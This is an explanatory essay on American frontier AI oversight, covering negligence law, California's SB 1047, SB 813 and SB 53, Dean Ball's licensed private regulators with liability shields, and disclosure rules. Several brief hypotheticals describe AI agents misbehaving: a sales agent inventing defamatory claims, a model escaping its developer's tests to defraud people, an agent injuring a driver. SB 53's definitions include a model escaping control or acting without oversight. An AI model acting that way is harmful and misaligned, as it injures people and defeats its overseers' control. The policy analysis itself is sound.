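# Private Governance and Transparency Rules as a Middle Path for Frontier AI Oversight

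## What the middle path is and why it was proposed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few firms that build them. American proposals for overseeing it range from relying on existing law, which lets people injured by an AI system sue, to creating a public regulator that can block a model. Some policy thinkers have proposed two arrangements in between. Under private governance, the government licenses private bodies to set safety standards and check developers against them, and developers who pass gain some protection from lawsuits. A transparency-only rule requires developers to publish or report what they do about safety but doesn't set a safety standard. Its supporters usually add a ban on punishing whistleblowers.

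California has tried both approaches. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the disclosure law, in September 2025. On 9 September 2026 he signed SB 813, which began as a private governance bill but had lost its central feature, a safe harbor (legal protection from some liability for those who meet a stated condition). Under the final text, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, developers need not hire an assessor, and an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

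### The default: negligence law

Where legislators have written no rules specifically for frontier AI, a developer mostly faces tort liability, the duty to pay damages for wrongfully injuring people or damaging property. Courts decide this liability case by case. The usual claim is negligence. California's Civil Code holds people responsible for injuries that result from their lack of "ordinary care or skill". A court therefore asks whether the developer took reasonable care and whether a reasonable developer could have foreseen the harm.

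*Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee staff's analysis of an early version of SB 813, states that this rule gives injured people some recourse and makes everyone else more careful because they might have to pay. Staff were therefore wary of immunity, which leaves victims to bear losses they did not cause and gives the immune party less reason to take care.

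Dean Ball, the writer who did most to develop the private governance proposal, thinks the rule will work badly for AI. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he imagined a startup that builds an automated sales agent on another firm's language model. A struggling company buys the agent and instructs it to sell more aggressively. In a small fraction of tens of thousands of conversations, the agent makes defamatory claims about competitors. Defamation is actionable, but the fault could lie with the company, the startup, the model's developer or some combination. Ball expects the plaintiff to sue whoever has the most money, probably the developer.

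He then imagined the trial. Questioned by the plaintiff's lawyer, the developer admits that it can't predict exactly what its model will output and doesn't fully understand how the model works. It also admits that it knew agents might behave harmfully, and had said so in a published risk management plan. Its openness therefore helps to prove that the harm was foreseeable. If the jury agrees, a single judge's opinion may shape how a whole industry builds its products, though no elected official chose the rule. Ball wrote that tort law "was never intended to be a policymaking instrument".

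The scenario is invented, and Ball concedes that courts might eventually settle on a standard of care that protects all but egregious conduct. The Senate staff were concerned about people injured by careless firms, while Ball was concerned about a careful firm that cannot tell in advance what a jury will count as careful.

Much of the dispute over private governance concerns how far a certificate should change such a lawsuit, and one simple case shows the options. An AI agent running a warehouse's machinery injures a delivery driver, who sues the model's developer. Under ordinary tort liability, the driver has to persuade the court that the developer was careless, and if he succeeds the developer pays his medical bills. A safe harbor might protect the developer because it had passed a private body's annual audit, and the strength of that protection depends on its legal form:

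- An affirmative defense is a fact that defeats a claim if the defendant proves it, even when the rest of the claim is true. The developer shows its certificate and wins, even if the driver has proved carelessness.
- A rebuttable presumption is something a court takes as true until contrary evidence overcomes it. The court starts by assuming that the certified developer took due care, but the driver can still win with, say, internal messages in which engineers shrugged off a warning.

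SB 813 offered developers an affirmative defense in its early versions and a rebuttable presumption in a later one, before legislators removed the protection altogether.

A transparency-only rule might require the developer to publish how it tests its agents, which the driver's lawyer could then read, but it would not change the status of the driver's lawsuit. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter, determines which government's rules apply. A provision in the 2025 federal budget bill would have banned state AI legislation for ten years, as economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye noted in the Washington Examiner's *AI governance at a crossroads*.

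### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed the California legislature in August 2024 but did not become law, and its failure began the search for a lighter approach. The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered models made by further training a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

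Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol, with a redacted copy for the public. The bill would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human supervision in ways that would be criminal for a person. The definition extended to other harms of comparable gravity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. From 2026, developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would also have given legal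 protection to employees who reported violations to the state.

The bill also created a state Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations, including updates to the definition of a covered model. The board was not a licensing agency, since developers did not need official approval before releasing a model. The Attorney General was responsible for enforcement and could sue. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained that fines would apply only if a developer's failure to take reasonable care caused or materially enabled a critical harm. Otherwise, the state could seek only a court order.

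SB 1047 applied reasonable care, the central idea of negligence law, to catastrophes. Ball, who opposed the bill, objected to this. He argued in Hyperdimensional that judges and juries would be ruling on scientific questions that the world's leading experts cannot settle.

The bill would have set a de facto national standard in the absence of federal law, and that prospect set off an intense industry lobbying campaign against it, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). OpenAI was among the opponents, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024).

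Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost rather than risk. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a smaller, specialized model might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading.

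Newsom still supported safety legislation when he vetoed the bill. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", he wrote, and he allowed that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. He objected to the bill's method and promised to work with legislators and experts on another. The state was already consulting three experts on guardrails, according to Orrick's *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial Frontier AI Bill* (2024). After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier models from a policy working group.

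Both lighter proposals drew on that report. Ball wrote that it recommended many of the functions his private regulators would perform. When Newsom signed SB 813, Sen. Jerry McNerney, its sponsor in the senate, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the bill put into law one of the panel's primary recommendations, independent third-party evaluation. The complaint about size had less effect. SB 53 still places its main publishing duty on "large" frontier developers, though it requires much less of them than SB 1047 did.

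### The two proposals

Ball's version of private governance is voluntary. A developer may submit to a licensed private regulator, which publishes standards and audits the developer against them once a year. In exchange, the developer gets a safe harbor from tort claims. Ball credits the underlying idea to Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's work on "regulatory markets." The 2025 versions of SB 813 called a private regulator a multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO). Since 2026, SB 813 and other bills have used the term independent verification organization (IVO) for a private assessor that government designates or licenses.

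The disclosure proposal requires developers to disclose their safety practices, but it requires no certificate and offers no legal protection. California's SB 53 makes a large frontier developer write, publish and follow a framework describing its approach to safety, including its use of national and international standards. The law also gives companies and the public a way to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks, and lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties for noncompliance (California Governor's Office, 2025). The state can penalize a developer for failing to disclose or for departing from its own framework, but it does not write the framework. A legislature could adopt both proposals, and California has come fairly close to doing so.

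### The conservatives who expect AGI

Many people on the American right distrust regulators, but fewer also believe that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work) is coming soon and carries serious risks. People who hold both views can be called "AGI-aware conservatives", though they have no organization or common program. The two most prominent are Ball and Samuel Hammond, both of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank.

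Ball worked in the White House for five months in 2025 and was the main staff writer on the administration's AI Action Plan. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025), he attributed much of the confusion in AI policy to disagreement over what "AI" means. Some people expect systems that can do all human cognitive labor end to end. Others call this impossible or don't take it seriously, even when they are enthusiastic about the technology. Ball is in the first group. He put the chance of general superintelligence within twenty years at 80 to 90 percent, according to a summary of his 2025 interview with Wiblin, a podcast host for the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

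That expectation leads him to favor some governance. He wrote in 2025 that the companies building these models will be so important that it is "very difficult for me to imagine no regulations" on them. But he also expects a central regulator to produce burdensome or outdated rules, move slowly, fall under the influence of special interests and treat unlike cases alike, criticisms that many conservatives would make of any agency.

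Ball's more distinctive argument is that AI is a governance technology. Governing is largely thinking, and AI automates thinking, so the people who oversee advanced AI will have tools that nobody can yet describe. A legislature that fixes the whole regime now would be designing it without those tools. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ball, who called himself "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist", said his big concern was that society would lock itself into "some suboptimal dynamic" and so bring about the world it feared. He favors competing private bodies because each can experiment and fail independently. But if nobody can foresee what good AI governance looks like, a state attorney general will also struggle to judge which private regulators deserve a license. Ball grants that it is reasonable to worry about the competence of both the attorney general and the private regulators, and calls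 his proposal an attempt.

Ball's views have changed as the technology has developed. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 in 2025, after the new "reasoning" models impressed him. In June 2026 he announced in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* that he would join OpenAI in July to lead a frontier AI policy team, while keeping a nonresident post at the foundation. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) named concentration of power as the largest long-run risk from AI. He argued that governments have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, but that a state that could automate force and draw its revenue from data centers might need very few of them. He still accepts that a "small but serious category of risks" calls for collective action, but wants that action kept "as narrow and modest as possible".

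Ball is the best-known advocate of private governance, and his affiliations matter when weighing his argument, though they don't refute it. He developed the proposal partly as a fellow of Fathom, a nonprofit that later sponsored SB 813 and considered itself qualified to become an MRO. He says he had no part in drafting or promoting any bill. He now works for OpenAI, which would gain from limits on liability, but he says the company has no say over what he publishes in his newsletter.

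Hammond, the foundation's director of AI policy and chief economist, focuses on institutions. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, a research group, he discussed how AI could swamp courts and regulators, much as attackers overwhelm a website with requests, and how falling transaction costs could push people toward private alternatives to government functions. If he is right, a new agency would have to take on frontier AI just as AI was overloading agencies in general. The Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, an interview with Hammond, presents his approach as "innovation-first" and describes a route between centralized control and uncontrollable chaos.

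Others on the right share the distrust but not the expectation. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, Swanson (2026) dismissed "fashionable AI fears" and called a safety partnership between government and the big AI companies the ultimate threat. He would rely on competition instead. Laye, in the Washington Examiner, endorsed Ball's licensing scheme and complained that governments had regulated imaginary risks decades away. So private governance can attract people who think the danger is remote and who may care more about the liability protection than the audits.

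## The case for licensed private regulators with liability protection

### Regulatory markets

Private governance began as a compulsory scheme without liability protection. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed that governments require companies that build or use AI to buy oversight from competing private regulators. Jack Clark was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar. They distinguished their plan from self-regulation because the government, rather than the industry, would decide what the oversight had to achieve.

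Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argued that the usual ways of regulating AI have either a technical or a democratic deficit. Legislatures and agencies have a technical deficit because they struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones. Industry standards bodies have the engineers to do this, but they have a democratic deficit because nobody elected those engineers to decide what counts as discrimination by a hiring algorithm. A regulatory market would leave the value judgments to government and the engineering to private firms.

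The government first sets an outcome, which can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. Private regulators then apply for licenses by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Every company in the market must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They aren't supposed to compete on leniency, because each has to meet the same outcome, and the government audits them and can suspend or revoke their licenses.

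Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier AI is red-teaming, which means attacking a model's safeguards to see whether they hold. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group then judges license applicants against the general principle that an applicant's testing must justify high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks won't get a model to help non-state groups make biological weapons. The experts decide what "high confidence" requires, revise that as they see how the first licensees perform, and may later add specific metrics.

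The market is meant to attract investment in tools for overseeing AI. Hadfield and Clark observe that companies spend billions on making AI more capable and very little on these tools, and they doubt that government engineers would have the incentives to invent them. If the law guaranteed customers, investors might fund the work. Nonprofit testing groups such as METR and Apollo Research could then raise more money, or startups could replace them. A private regulator could also hold licenses from several countries, so that a company could satisfy many governments through one regulator even if those governments never agreed on a common standard.

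Hadfield and Clark do not recommend the model everywhere. They write that if only two or three companies develop some kind of AI, it will be hard to sustain several regulators, because each regulator needs several clients and must face a real risk of losing them. Frontier AI is close to that case. They also warn that government would still need money and technical staff to oversee the regulators.

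Competing private overseers are rare, but London's Alternative Investment Market uses them. Private firms there compete for clients as "nominated advisers". A company can list only if it retains one of these firms, which vouches for the company's fitness to list, advises it afterward and reports breaches to the exchange.

### What Ball changed

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) keeps Clark and Hadfield's competing licensed regulators but makes joining voluntary. A developer can stay under ordinary negligence law or join and receive protection from lawsuits. Clark and Hadfield had suggested that voluntary industry efforts might come first, as a step toward government oversight. Ball makes the choice permanent so that private governance has to compete with the courts.

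Ball also changed who sets the goals, though this has attracted less attention. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to set outcomes and so remedy the democratic deficit. Ball's licensing commission would judge whether an applicant had the technical ability to reduce physical injury and property loss, but it would have no broad power to make rules. The private regulator would write the standards. Once legislators had data, they could add targets, such as a limit on harmful incidents. Until then, the public would have less say over what "safe enough" means than in a regulatory market.

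The plan has seven elements:

1. A legislature authorizes a commission to license private regulators that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of industry. A federal commission might include the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a state one might include the attorney general and the heads of public research universities. Ideally it licenses several regulators.
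2. A developer may opt in. The private regulator certifies that the developer meets its published standards for safety and security, and audits the developer once a year.
3. The certified developer gets a safe harbor from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The commission periodically audits each private regulator and decides whether to renew its license.
5. The safe harbor does not cover a developer that behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, which means carelessness far worse than the ordinary kind.
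6. The private regulator can take away a developer's protection if the developer stops complying.
7. The commission can revoke the license of a regulator that is itself negligent, for instance by ignoring violations. Every developer that the regulator certified then loses protection.

Ball prefers to regulate the company rather than the model, because developers now update their models almost weekly and rules based on a model's size missed the new reasoning models. He would leave private regulators mostly free to choose their methods. He suggests keeping them independent by making their staff sell any shares in AI companies, barring recent industry employees from their boards, or capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

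License revocation is his main guard against a race to the bottom, in which developers all choose the most lenient regulator. In Hyperdimensional, he described two fictional developers, Ganthropic and BlopenAI, that use the same lax regulator. Ganthropic releases a model with a well-known weakness that would have been expensive to fix, and an attacker uses it to steal the data of hundreds of millions of people. State attorneys general discover that the regulator had quietly let Ganthropic skip some requirements. The regulator loses its license, and both companies lose their liability protection. BlopenAI, which did nothing wrong, can look for another regulator, but Ganthropic may struggle to find one that will accept it.

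A statute would have to settle some details missing from the story, such as whether BlopenAI stays protected for harm that happened before the revocation and how long it has to find a new regulator.

### How much the shield covers

In Hyperdimensional, Ball proposed giving certified developers a safe harbor from "all tort liability" in the state. In the paper, he proposes a much narrower protection that covers only misuse by others. A certified developer would still be liable for ordinary corporate accidents, violations of civil rights or consumer protection statutes, and harm from its own use of a model. For example, if a model escaped from a developer's internal tests and began defrauding people, the victims could sue the developer.

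The difference matters to the delivery driver injured by an AI agent that ran a warehouse's machinery. Under the broader shield, the developer's certificate would defeat his claim against the developer unless it had been at least grossly negligent. Under the narrower shield, if the warehouse's managers had told the agent to ignore a safety check, a court might call that misuse, and the driver could sue only the warehouse. But if the warehouse followed the instructions and the agent made a mistake, there was no misuse, and the driver could still sue the developer.

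Many cases would fall in between. In Ball's example of the sales agent that defames competitors, the managers asked only for more aggressive selling, and the model came up with the false claims. Lawyers would have to argue whether that request was misuse, so the narrower shield would leave developers with some of the uncertainty that Ball wants to remove.

The paper also offers softer variants. The full safe harbor could apply only to incidents below some limit, such as $500 million of property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above the limit, the developer would get either a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care or no protection. Alternatively, the presumption could replace the safe harbor for every tort claim. Ball expects some developers would then decline to join, but he thinks the spirit of the plan would survive. He also notes that a damage limit would require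 some neutral party to estimate the damages before a lawsuit, whereas courts normally work them out during one.

### Ball's reasons

A single AI regulator would give every interest group one office to lobby. Ball draws on public choice economics, which studies regulators as people with incentives of their own. He accepts the worry that AI companies would shape the rules, but he is just as concerned about groups whose income AI threatens, including schools, health care, finance, lawyers and the media. Any of them might persuade a regulator to require that a licensed professional review AI work that competes with the profession's own. He wants elected legislators to settle such conflicts openly. The commission he proposes would have less to offer lobbyists because it could not write general rules, although a group that won it over could still block or revoke licenses.

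Ball also thinks government is too slow and too poorly funded for the job. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls often had bipartisan support, but the bureau was short of money and ran on outdated computer systems. He expects philanthropists to fund private regulators more reliably than Congress would fund an agency. Private regulators could also pass safety information between developers, which hesitate to share it directly for fear of antitrust investigations. He concedes that the American and British governments staffed their AI safety institutes with capable experts, which weakens any claim that government cannot hire them.

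Ball's case against juries rests partly on the record of tort law. He notes that most claims end in dismissal or a settlement, so few produce a precedent from which other companies can learn what reasonable care requires. By most estimates, victims receive about half the money awarded, and the rest goes to legal fees and other costs. He contrasts this with the federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, an alternative to suing, in which victims receive an estimated 85 percent.

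People injured by a vaccine can claim from a compensation program, but none of the seven elements of Ball's plan creates one for people injured by someone else's misuse of AI. Those victims can still sue whoever misused the AI, though a scammer or hacker may have no money, live abroad or never be found.

Liability may also discourage developers from disclosing risks. In Hyperdimensional, Ball imagined a developer that discovers an unlikely but very damaging risk that no outside researcher has noticed and that would be expensive to fix. Publishing the risk could hurt the developer in court, as in Ball's imagined trial. A liability shield would weaken the motive to keep quiet, and a developer that deceived its regulator would lose the shield. But a private regulator would still have to ask the right questions, because certification alone doesn't make a developer disclose a risk that nobody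 else suspects.

Ball's remaining argument follows from his belief that AI is a governance technology. He expects private regulators to use AI to write new tests automatically and AI agents to monitor their clients continuously. If competition showed that one method was best, legislators could make it mandatory, and he would consider that a success.

### The comparison with railroads and telephones

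Ball's central legal argument is that AI will become a foundation for other activity, as railroads, telephones, electricity and the internet did. American law mostly protects the providers of such technologies from lawsuits over what their customers do. The victims of a telephone scam can't sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay if its badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer misuses the electricity. In Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II*, he wrote that if Anthropic's models came to underlie output in nearly every industry, no firm could bear the risk of being liable for all of that activity.

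Ball illustrates the point with a fable in which humans are still basically apes. One of them finds a spring whose water gives the drinker full human intelligence, fences it off, and sells the water. Ball asks whether the seller should be liable for everything anyone ever does with that intelligence, and he answers that nobody would stay in that business under such a rule.

The comparison is strongest when a developer has little influence over the harm. If a thief uses a chatbot to polish a letter, suing the developer makes about as much sense as suing the phone company. The comparison is weaker when the model does the harmful work itself, because a language model can compose a swindler's words, choose the victims and write the software, while a telephone line only carries the words. Ball says of his sales agent that the language model "literally committed the tort".

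Developers can also do more about misuse than a power company, which can't tell whether its current is running a lamp or a forger's printer. An AI developer that serves its model over the internet can monitor requests, refuse some of them and make the model harder to trick. Ball himself lists usage monitoring and resistance to tricks among the safeguards for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. He also says it would be unjust to leave every AI-enabled fraud to the police at the taxpayer's expense. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are a harder case because their developers often can't monitor use. Ball fears that courts would in effect hold those developers liable however careful they were.

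The older industries also got their protection on different terms. Ball grants that many of them are among the most heavily regulated in the country, and a telephone or power company can't opt out of its regulator. So the precedent fits Hadfield and Clark's compulsory scheme better than Ball's optional one. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* concludes that private governance of railroads, finance and the internet coordinated technical matters well but also "required something more". In finance, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, the private body that regulates thousands of brokerage firms.

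Protection from lawsuits hasn't been limited to foundational technologies. The legal scholar Betsy Grey lists airlines after the September 11 attacks, gun manufacturers, and industries that state and federal legislation shielded during the COVID-19 pandemic. Legislatures evidently grant shields for many reasons, so a history of shields doesn't show that they are good policy. The internet is the most disputed precedent. Dylan Moses argues in a Harvard Law Review note, introduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Beyond Section 230* (2025), that the country must not repeat the mistakes it made over platform liability in the internet era.

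Ball doesn't think the comparison justifies liability protection on its own. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that this "would probably be unwise", because developers need some incentive to build AI responsibly. The plan therefore depends on certification making developers at least as careful as the threat of a lawsuit would.

### When a developer would join

A developer that cares only about money joins if certification costs less than the damages it expects to avoid, reduced by the chance that it loses the shield. Let *C* be the yearly cost of certification, *D* the yearly damages that the shield is expected to save, and *p* the chance that the shield is gone when the developer needs it. The developer joins if

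*C* < *D* × (1 − *p*).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ordinary claims over misuse would cost a developer $10 million in an average year. The developer also faces a 1.5 percent yearly chance of a disaster costing $2 billion, which averages $30 million a year, so *D* is $40 million. Certification costs $10 million a year, including fees, staff time and safety work the developer would otherwise have skipped. If *p* is 20 percent, the shield is worth $32 million a year, which is more than certification costs, so the developer joins.

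| Case | *C* ($ million) | *D* ($ million) | *p* | Value of shield ($ million) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 40 | 20% | 32 | Joins |
| No realistic chance of a disaster | 10 | 10 | 20% | 8 | Stays out |
| Strict standard that delays releases | 35 | 40 | 20% | 32 | Stays out |
| Regulator likely to lose its license | 10 | 40 | 80% | 8 | Stays out |
| No protection above $500 million | 10 | 10 | 20% | 8 | Stays out |
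| Presumption of care above $500 million | 10 | 16 | 20% | 12.8 | Joins |

The last row assumes that the presumption defeats one disaster claim in five, which adds $6 million to *D*. Nobody knows how often a presumption would actually defeat a claim. Without the presumption, a $500 million limit removes the protection this developer values most, so the softer variants can change who takes part.

The formula overstates the shield's value in one respect, because it uses the same *p* for small and large claims. A disaster would trigger an investigation of the regulator and give the victims' lawyers strong reason to allege gross negligence. If *p* stays at 20 percent for ordinary claims but rises to 70 percent for a disaster, the starting case is worth $17 million instead of $32 million, which is still enough for the developer to join.

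It's also unclear whether the shield would attract the most careful developers. A careful company expects fewer successful claims, so it gains less from protection, although it may also spend less on meeting the standard. Joining benefits a developer only while the shield is worth more than the cost of meeting the standard, though Ball called it "all upside" because a developer can leave whenever it likes. He also expects that large corporate customers, especially in regulated industries, may prefer a certified supplier. The formula omits this benefit, which could matter more to some developers than protection from lawsuits.

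An article in The Dispatch pointed out that developers will join the plan's private governance system only if liability is inconvenient enough, so improving liability law would be counterproductive. If courts made negligence rules clearer and more predictable, *D* in the formula would fall. They would also remove some of the uncertainty that Ball complains about, which is part of the reason to have private regulators.

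### Replies to the proposal

In *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, found much of the plan appealing and thought it might survive in the political climate of the time. He had commented on a shared copy of Ball's post, Ball had answered some of the comments, and they had opened the document to everyone. Brundage said that the exchange reached no conclusion and that, after Ball's thoughtful replies, he wasn't sure he endorsed everything he had written. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, called the proposal strong but saw limits in how it would handle transformative AI.

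Readers of Hyperdimensional criticized the liability shield. One thought a full exemption too extreme, since no set of rules can list every risk and companies that fear paying for a bad outcome look for the risks the rules missed. He would reduce liability for a developer with a high audit score but not abolish it. Ball's narrower shield and softer variants partly address his concern. Another reader objected that no existing safety assessment was good enough to support a certificate. A third, in another set of Hyperdimensional comments, agreed that most current standards allow only process audits, which check whether a company follows its procedures and can't establish whether its model is safe. Ball answers that competition will produce better methods, but the first developers would get their protection before those methods existed.

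Another weakness is that a private regulator risks only its future fees if it certifies a careless developer. The law could require it to put up capital, which could compensate victims when whoever misused the AI can't pay. Developers could also keep more of the risk. If liability protection stopped well below $500 million in losses and developers had to insure against losses above that limit, insurers would have a reason to inspect developers' testing and to charge less to those with strict regulators.

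Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's policy working group that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that nobody can sue has little to insure. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) proposes replacing the certificates with a requirement that developers carry liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own capital on each risk assessment.

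Legislators could also require private regulators to publish their test methods and results, and give outsiders a chance to attack a model before or soon after its release. All of these changes would make a certificate more trustworthy. Most would also make joining more burdensome or reduce the liability protection, so fewer developers would join an optional system.

### Fathom's version and the scholars' letter

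Fathom, the nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, took the idea to state legislatures because it considered federal legislation unrealistic. In the version Fathom published in 2025, a state attorney general licenses the private regulators, called MROs, and AI companies can volunteer for certification. A certified company gets an affirmative defense against claims for personal injury and property damage unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The MRO can revoke the company's certificate, and the attorney general can revoke the MRO's license. Fathom did not limit the defense to misuse by customers, so its plan is closer to the one in Ball's newsletter than to the one in his paper. A certified company could have raised this defense against the injured delivery driver even if the AI agent had failed on its own.

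California's SB 813 began as a bill along these lines. Fathom's *The Merits of SB 813* (2025), signed by 21 scholars and researchers, urged legislators on 17 April 2025 to support it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, and Samuel Hammond. They argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies, that independent experts could update safety standards to keep up, and that publishing the standards would make the industry more transparent. They mentioned the liability protection only briefly, as "certain legal protections under state law".

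Hadfield also signed, although the bill made optional what she and Clark had wanted to be compulsory. She and Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman explained the system behind the bill on *Private Governance*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

The letter showed that the proposal could win over people who disagreed about much else. Politico's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported that some of the signatories, including Hammond, had opposed SB 1047 the year before or stayed out of the debate over it. The letter offered less evidence that the system would work. The signatories described the bill as both the first of its kind and built on proven regulatory models, but named none of those models.

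Fathom then moved back toward Hadfield and Clark's approach. In its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, government sets the safety goals and private assessors (IVOs) turn them into technical criteria. In October 2025 Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that the next version of SB 813 would change the type of legal protection. He said certification could not remove all risk but would leave less than the industry standard did. By 2026 Fathom was offering certified products a rebuttable presumption of compliance or "evidentiary support in litigation", both weaker than the defense it had started with.

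Interest in IVOs spread as the liability protection attached to them shrank. In April 2026 Virginia ordered a study of an IVO framework, according to Fathom (2026), and Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot program in which the state sets the standards and IVOs check whether they are met. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that in June two members of Congress, one from each party, released a draft federal framework that mentions IVOs by name.

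In July, Google proposed a different design, an industry-based Frontier AI Regulatory Organization modeled on FINRA and overseen by a federal agency. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described it on a podcast, *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI* (Frazier and Walker, 2026). A single organization would avoid the problem of finding enough clients for several regulators, but developers would have no rival regulator to switch to. Ball, like Hadfield and Clark, had counted on competition between regulators to improve oversight.

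## The case for requiring disclosure and little else

A private regulator needs a safety standard before it can certify anyone, and some critics of Ball's plan doubt that a good enough standard exists. A transparency-only rule doesn't need one, because the state only holds developers to the practices they publish and leaves outsiders to judge whether those practices are adequate.

Ball explained his support for such a rule in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. He thinks there is enough evidence that frontier models can help with cyberattacks and dangerous biology to justify "modest policy action", though nobody knows when or how the harm will come. Since he distrusts detailed government rules, he would have developers choose their own safeguards and disclose them to the public. In his interview with Wiblin, he said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", and disclosure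 gives it information to act on.

Anthropic, which had little to lose from a mandate because it already published its safety policy, also argued in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* that disclosure would give policymakers evidence on whether they need stricter rules. When it endorsed SB 53, it added that without a legal duty, developers of increasingly powerful models would have growing reasons to cut back on safety and disclosure. If disclosure is mainly a way to gather evidence, legislators might later replace it with something stronger, but they should keep it whatever else they do if it mainly stops companies from backsliding.

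Outsiders don't know the right standard either, which limits how well they can judge a safety plan. They can still compare one company's plan with another's, point out a missing test, and notice when a company weakens a promise.

### Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal

Ball first made the case for disclosure with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance and alignment researcher at OpenAI who ran the AI Futures Project. Their article, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), appeared in TIME 16 days after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The two still disagreed about that bill, but both were deeply uncertain about where AI was going. Forecasters' expectations for the next decade ranged from an advance like the invention of word processing to AGI.

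Ball and Kokotajlo observed that the leading companies did most of the advanced research and rarely published it. The companies also said that AI policy should be democratic, but the two thought this impossible if the public had no idea what the companies were building. Legislators might pass "clueless laws" or fail to act when they should. At worst, only a few companies and senior officials would know that world-changing systems existed.

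They proposed four measures:

- **New capabilities.** When a developer first sees a model reach a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one, it tells the public. It reveals only that the model has the capability, not how the developer achieved it. The federal AI Safety Institute could pass on the news without naming the company.
- **Training goals.** The developer publishes its model spec, a document describing how it wants the model to behave. Users can then tell whether strange behavior is deliberate, and critics can find mistakes in the document. Ball and Kokotajlo also thought people had a democratic right to know what principles powerful systems were learning to follow.
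- **Safety cases.** The developer publishes its argument that a model will pursue its intended goals, or at least won't cause a catastrophe. It can redact sensitive details, and no regulator has to approve the argument.
- **Whistleblower protections.** Legislators start from the protections in the last version of SB 1047, which both men considered close to ideal.

Governments could require these measures, or companies could adopt them voluntarily. Ball and Kokotajlo could agree on them because disclosure is useful whichever of them is right about the danger. It gives earlier warning of a catastrophe, and it also provides evidence that could show a proposed rule is unnecessary, which helps people who fear overregulation.

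### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 put part of this approach into law. The final text (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

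Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
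- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

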